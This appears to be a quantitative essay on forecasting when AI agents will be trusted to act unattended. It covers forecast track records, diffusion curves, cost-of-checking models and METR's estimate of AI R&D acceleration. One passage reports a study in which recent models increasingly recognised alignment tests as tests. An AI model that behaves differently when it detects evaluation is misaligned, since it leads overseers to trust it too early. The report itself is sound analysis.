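| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
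| Respondents to a forecasting survey: the same score by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| LEAP experts: longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |
| Cotra: AI research fit for a top mathematics journal by the end of 2026 | About 20% likely | Done in spirit by August | Too slow |
| Cotra: combined annualised revenue of three AI companies in December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | Too slow |
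| *AI 2027*: speed-up of AI research from AI | Set at 100% | 17% of the prediction | Too fast |
| Cotra: AI organises a child's party by the end of 2026 | About 80% likely | Unclear in August | Possibly too fast |

(For the third row, Naam gives the same model about 4 hours, which would already exceed the forecast.)

The 2025 results mostly contradict the common view. Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in her survey. She also badly underestimated revenue, although a baseline that was too low may explain some of that error. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, but the best score that year was about 37%.

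In 2026 the benchmark errors changed direction, most sharply in mathematics. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward, by 2040. That equals a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with Claude in November 2026. Together with the other mathematical results, this suggests that the experts expected much slower progress, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

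There is less evidence on everyday use. Revenue is a poor measure of it, because a few programmers running agents all night can spend more on them than thousands of shoppers do, and agents cost the same whether or not a person approves each action. Results on revenue also conflict. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay of that name, finds that the essay's benchmark predictions came true but revenue fell well behind its forecast of about $100 billion a year.

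How easily someone can check the work better explains the forecasting errors of 2026. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports one such error in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Its forecaster had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but the true ratio seems to be about 20. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Agents have not exceeded forecasts at organising parties and weddings, which no program can score.

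This pattern rests on a few forecasts by a small group of people, so it could easily be coincidence. It still gives forecasters a reason not to extrapolate from 2026's surprises in mathematics to unattended purchasing.

Longer records are rare. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions for past years, a hit rate of 48%. Whether that rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, which can't be judged because they carry no probabilities.

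### Why agreement can mislead

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many of them as responding to the same METR report, so their revisions are not all independent evidence. Mowshowitz noted elsewhere that METR's staff had not expected a large speed-up either, and outsiders can't check the parts of the report that Anthropic redacted. If METR's estimate is wrong, many of the new forecasts are wrong too.

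A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure) are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding 90 more with the same correlation would barely change that number.

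The forecasters also read each other's drafts. Redwood Research thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Such exchanges catch mistakes but also spread assumptions, although they don't force agreement. Mowshowitz read the same METR report and still puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

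That Redwood Research article examines Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. A company raising money benefits if investors believe such a date, and an imprecise definition makes the prediction harder to refute. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to work out a testable version itself, which it thought unlikely to come true. Gartner has a different incentive, because worried customers buy advice. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and a forecast of imminent danger supports that goal, but the group also publishes its errors.

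Forecasters can disagree by decades even about similar-sounding milestones. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median date if that happens was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then. Lifland and colleagues give a similar probability, 35% to 65%, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel answered six months earlier, and its definition adds a cost limit and a vote, but none of these differences could plausibly account for the 22-year gap.

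Small details of wording can also reverse an answer. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey on government restrictions closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count, though most people would call it a government restriction on an AI model, because the question was about a first release and Anthropic had already released both models.

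## How a date is calculated, and why the answers differ

Since hardly any published forecast covers unattended agents among strangers, a forecaster who wants a date for them has to calculate one. The calculation has three steps:

date of routine use = date agents can do the work + delay before people permit it + time for use to spread

In the first step, the forecaster chooses a required level of ability and extends the trend until it reaches that level. Suppose the workshop owner wants an agent that gets nine oak orders in ten right. If the best agents are three doublings of the time horizon short of that, and each doubling takes seven months, the wait is 21 months. Requiring 99 orders in 100 would add one to two years by Ord's formula, so the choice of level can matter as much as the trend.

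The second step depends on how soon people hand over control once an agent is reliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of roughly 16 hours won't by itself persuade American companies to do so. In programming the delay was short, since Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default in August. There is no such record yet for payments. The delay can be negative if an owner hands over the company card before the agent is reliable.

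The three waits overlap, because firms adopt agents for easy jobs while harder ones are still out of reach. Adding the waits together treats each as starting when the previous one ends, so the resulting date tends to be too late. The first two waits are already over for some of the work at firms that use agents widely, and only the wait for agents to spread remains to be calculated for that work.

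### The diffusion curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped path called a diffusion curve. A few firms adopt early, then many adopt in a short period, and the last ones hold out. The usual formula for this path is the logistic curve:

share(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date in years, m is the date at which half of all firms use the technology, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the share of firms that use the technology divided by the share that don't. On a logistic curve the odds multiply by the same factor every year. At half, the odds are 1, so the wait is:

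years until half = ln(1 / starting odds) / ln(yearly factor)

As an illustration, a forecast could start from 15% of firms in spring 2026, Deloitte's figure for companies with "scaled" use of agents. The odds are then 15/85, or about 0.18, and must grow 5.7-fold for the share to reach half. If the odds triple each year, the share is 35% in spring 2027, passes half around the end of 2027, and reaches 61% in spring 2028. If the odds grow by 50% each year, the share is only 28% in spring 2028 and passes half in the second half of 2030.

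Both growth rates are assumptions, but earlier cases give some idea of which is more plausible. The table shows several of these cases as yearly growth factors, including McKinsey's survey figures for companies that use agents at scale.

| Where the yearly factor comes from | Yearly factor | Date half is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed fast growth | 3 | Around the end of 2027 |
| Agents at large companies (27% to 40% in a year) | 1.8 | Spring 2029 |
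| High-frequency traders' share of US share trading, 2005 to 2009 | 1.6 | Spring 2030 |
| Assumed slow growth | 1.5 | Second half of 2030 |
| Electric motors in American factories, 1900 to about 1920 | 1.16 | 2038 |
| Agents at smaller companies (21% to 22% in a year) | 1.06 | 2055 |

The last date is nearly meaningless, because sampling error could easily produce or hide a one-point change. In the other cases, the odds less than triple each year, except in programming, where they grow faster. In a study with data up to April 2026, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. When a share is small, its odds grow about as fast as the share itself, so these odds also more than doubled within months. A forecaster who expects the odds for business use in general to triple every year is assuming that it will spread more like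 coding agents than like anything else in the table.

Any stricter threshold would also be reached later than these dates. A company could tell Deloitte that it had scaled its agents even if a person approved every payment they made. If only a third of the 15%, or 5% of all firms, let agents change outside systems without approval, that share would reach half about 13 months later with tripling odds, in January 2029, and about three years later with the slower growth, in 2033.

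The formula also assumes that every firm eventually adopts. If 40% of firms never will, because their work is too sensitive or their suppliers refuse agents, the curve levels off at 60%. With the same tripling, adoption then reaches half of all firms in late 2028 instead of late 2027. If more than half never adopt, there is no such date. Data can't show where the curve will level off while the share is still near 15%, because a curve that levels off at 60% looks much like one that levels off at 100% at that stage.

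### When checking costs more than the work

Firms have to want agents as well as trust them, and that depends partly on price. An economic model built on Ord's formula calculates when an agent becomes cheaper than a person, including the cost of checking its work. It relies on a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who found that an agent's risk of failure may fall as it gets further into a task. Ord has said that Hamilton is probably right. The success rate becomes:

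P = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

As before, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. The new term, κ (kappa), describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. When κ is 1, the risk is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's original. When κ is lower, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail later. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, who learn a job as they do it. The economic model uses 0.70.

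If each failed attempt leads to a fresh one, an agent needs 1/P attempts on average. The cost of one success is therefore:

cost = t × (cost of running + cost of checking) / P

In the model's base case, running an agent costs $17.60 for each hour the task would take a person. Someone paid $150 an hour checks each attempt, which takes 20% as long as doing the task. Checking therefore adds $30 per hour of task length, or 63% of the $47.60 total. Having that person do the task instead would cost $150 an hour, so the agent is cheaper only if it succeeds at least 32% of the time (47.60/150). With κ at 0.70, the agent meets this threshold on tasks up to about twice as long as its time horizon.

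For a month-long job of 160 hours, the agent needs a horizon of about 78 hours to compete. If running it were free, it would still need 48 hours, because a person would still have to read the failed attempts. The difference is 0.7 of a doubling, so at seven months per doubling, cheaper chips could bring the date forward by at most about five months.

Under the model, agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long plans around January 2029. A five-hour horizon has to double five times to reach 160 hours, and at seven months per doubling that takes 35 months from February 2026. This date does not depend on κ, because the success rate at t = h is 50% for any κ. But κ has a large effect at the reliability a business would want. At κ = 0.70, a 90% success rate on month-long plans requires a horizon almost 15 times as long, which takes another 27 months, until April 2031.

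### January 2029 against newer data

The five-hour starting point was soon out of date. The table shows when an agent would have a 50% chance of completing a 160-hour task, recalculated from later measurements at two doubling times that METR has reported.

| Starting horizon | 7 months per doubling | 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, February 2026 (the model's figure) | January 2029 | August 2027 |
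| 12 hours, February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| 2 h 13 min, October 2026 (OpenAI's own research tasks) | May 2030 | August 2028 |

The model's forecast is at least nine months too late for METR's tasks, and perhaps almost two years, but it may be too early for OpenAI's. The figure of 2 hours 13 minutes for OpenAI's tasks comes from a curve fitted to the company's published success rates. It doubled about every five months between March and October, and at that pace it would reach 160 hours around May 2029. The January 2029 estimate is therefore out of date for clean test tasks but still reasonable for real work, although for a different reason from the model's.

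In the economic model, κ is a fixed property of how AI models work, so it should not change as they improve. The measured 50% and 80% horizons imply a κ of about 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.67 for GPT-5, 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.82 for Mythos Preview. The average is 0.70, which matches the assumed value, and there is no trend towards the human figure. But the values vary so much that a real change could easily go unnoticed. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a κ below 1, even if the risk is constant within every task, so the measured κ may partly result from the mix of tasks in METR's collection rather than from the agents.

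METR (2026) has since proposed a direct measure of cost, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an agent get the same improvement for their money. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the first results, from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300.

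At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. The economic model gives about 25 hours for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, so two different methods roughly agree. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the best agents in the contest were not the ones with a measured 12-hour horizon. The contest also shows why checking costs money even when entries are scored by time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR's careful verification showed that their gains were random noise.

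Other evidence suggests that the model underestimates the cost of checking. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed automated tests. If half of the passing work is unacceptable, an agent has to pass the tests 63% of the time, instead of 32%, to cost less than a person. The longest job worth giving it shrinks from twice its horizon to just over half its horizon. If horizons double every seven months, this delays the break-even date by about 13 months.

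If software did more of the checking and cut human review from 20% of the task's length to 5%, break-even would come about six months earlier. Anthropic made roughly this change with auto mode, though auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not poor work.

Two other assumptions make the model too favorable to agents. It assumes each retry has an independent chance of success, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the METR tasks it attempted repeatedly, and retrying those only adds cost. It also assumes a failure only wastes time. If a failed oak order sends $900 to a fraudster, an agent that succeeds half the time would lose an average of $900 for each order it gets right, which would outweigh every other cost in the calculation.

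### No natural scale for capability

Extending a trend requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Temperature has one, since the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no such scale. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

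The units of each popular measure of AI ability depend on an assumption. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, on the assumption that the same S-shaped curve relates ability to scores on every benchmark. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A differently shaped curve could fit the same scores and give different units. Test designers also write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the abilities they measure.

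Time horizons look more solid because they are measured in hours, but an extra hour may not always mean the same gain in ability. If it did, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from nearly five hours to twelve, would be larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks that is absurd, and so do most people who plot horizons by doublings rather than by hours.

The choice of scale can move a date by years. According to Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 has twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, or about twelve hours compared with six. A straight line through these two points reaches 160 hours in March 2030 on a scale of hours, but in autumn 2026 on a scale of doublings. Two points are too few for a careful forecast, but longer series have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures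 of progress and compared how well each predicted later results. On individual measures, several accelerating curves did about equally well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. One of the eight, the hyperbola, goes to infinity on a particular date.

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by counting finished jobs. A company could give every new model the same 50 oak orders and permit unattended buying once a model completes 45 of them successfully. The company could see when that happens without a scale of ability, but a forecaster would still need one to predict the date.

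### Outgrown tests and unreleased models

Once a test is too easy for models, the starting point of the calculation becomes uncertain. If the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, starting from the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 (5 hours) gives models even odds of completing a month-long task in January 2029. Starting from the upper end (66 hours) moves that date to November 2026. The uncertainty in measuring one model therefore shifts the forecast by more than two years. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but METR has to find people to do them and time their work, which takes a month for a month-long task.

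Models have also started to recognise tests. In its notes, METR describes a November 2026 study in which investigating agents examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because a setting looked fake. This affects the permission step more than the capability step. A company that trusts good behaviour in tests may let an agent act alone too early, while one that distrusts the tests may wait for a record of real use, which takes longer to build.

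AI companies' unreleased models create a different gap, because a forecaster who looks only at public models will be months late in judging what exists. METR's autumn study of Anthropic included three such models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that including them raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

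For the workshop, though, public models are the right ones to count, because it can't buy oak with a model it can't access. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a model of the same class reached the public in June, so in that case the correction was about two months.

### Definitions that change

Suppose a survey finds 15% of firms using agents in spring 2026 and 35% a year later. The odds that a firm uses agents have roughly tripled, and if they keep growing at that rate, half of firms will use agents by late 2027. Now suppose the second survey also counted chatbots that look up an order, and this looser definition added ten percentage points. Without those ten points, the share is 25%, the odds have grown 1.9-fold, and at that rate the share reaches half in early 2029, more than a year later.

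Capability measures change as well. As Lewis notes, Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 on its index and now gives it 150, only because it reset the scale. Smaller revisions are harder to notice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index in November 2026, and METR's change of tasks in January shortened its estimated doubling time by a month. To measure growth, a forecaster should recalculate the old figures by the new method or keep the two series separate.

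### Halts, laws and forecasts that change behaviour

A logistic curve doesn't account for a disaster that interrupts adoption. Suppose the odds are tripling each year and there is a 15% chance that a serious incident stops new adoption for two years. The average delay is less than four months, but the actual delay would be either zero or two years. An 85% chance of the end of 2027 and a 15% chance of the end of 2029 would therefore be a better forecast than early 2028. If firms also withdrew agents during the halt, so that the share fell from 35% to 25%, returning to 35% would take five more months.

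The effect of a law depends on which step it slows. The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September concerns how fast companies improve their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reports. A slowdown of that kind would delay new abilities, but firms could keep adopting the agents already on sale. A ban on unattended payments would stop routine purchases by agents, however good the models became.

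Forecasts can also change the outcome they describe. If merchants expect agents to arrive in large numbers by 2028, they may build order forms for them and so bring the date forward. Investors' expectations can have a similar effect on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that the largest AI companies plan data centres costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, so their growth depends on investors expecting it. A warning can have the opposite effect. If a forecast of widespread fraud in 2028 persuades banks to block agents' payments, the fraud doesn't happen and the forecast turns out to be wrong.

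Other people's reactions could move the date earlier or later, and there is no good way to estimate the effect in months. A forecaster can at least state which reactions the date assumes. For example, the forecast "Half of large firms by 2029 if banks keep their current rules" can still be checked after the banks change them.

### Is the trend itself changing?

All these calculations extend a past rate of progress, but that rate seems to have changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

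The public evidence that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up is thin. Employees using the best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. If half of a project's time went on waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times as fast would speed up the project only 1.8 times. (The half is invented.)

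The amount of code produced shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled each researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

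A rival explanation is that Anthropic spent more on computing. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But steady growth in spending can't explain a speed-up in progress, and METR is confident that growth in training compute had not accelerated. Toby Ord makes a stronger version of the argument, pointing out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that allowing for this reduces the speed-up in the test scores to about 1.4 times.

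The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Later models will provide a better test, because progress should return to its old pace if the jump was a one-off. Anthropic now says in its stock market listing filing that it has passed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year.

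Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* says that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to graphs of capability. Market indicators have accelerated too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) finds that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises, even if neither company grows any faster than before.

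METR's finding also may not apply to open environments, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check. Infobae reports METR's warning that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. In Epoch AI's analysis of the earlier acceleration, in 2024, three measures sped up and a fourth, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Agents that deal with strangers may also get few attempts, so they could miss much of the speed-up.

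Forecasters who accept the finding still have to apply it to the right baseline. During most of METR's comparison period, time horizons were already doubling every three to four months, not every seven. Doubling the speed again would cut the doubling time to 1.8 months. At that rate, the best models would have gone from 16 hours in May 2026 to 160 hours in November, four or five times Todd's estimate for the best models available. Either progress on the index doesn't translate directly into time horizons, or most of the gain is in models that Anthropic has not released.

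The dispute between Ord and METR affects the date of routine use less than the assumed growth rate for adoption does. If, at the old pace, agents would be able to do a job 12 months from now, a speed-up of 1.4 times cuts the wait to about nine months and a speed-up of 2 times cuts it to six. The two assumed growth rates for adoption give dates 32 months apart. The dispute matters more for abilities that are further away. If, at the old pace, agents were five years from haggling safely with strangers, the two speed-ups would give dates 13 months apart.

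A fast trend may not last that long either. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing computing power even faster would require dramatic economic changes. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, considers a slowdown in the growth of computing power around 2028. If the doubling time for task length then rose from 7 months to 14, the date when an agent has even odds of completing a month-long task would slip from January 2029 to January 2030, starting from five hours in February 2026. Starting from Opus 4.6's twelve hours, it would slip only from April to July 2028, because most of the doublings would have happened before the slowdown.
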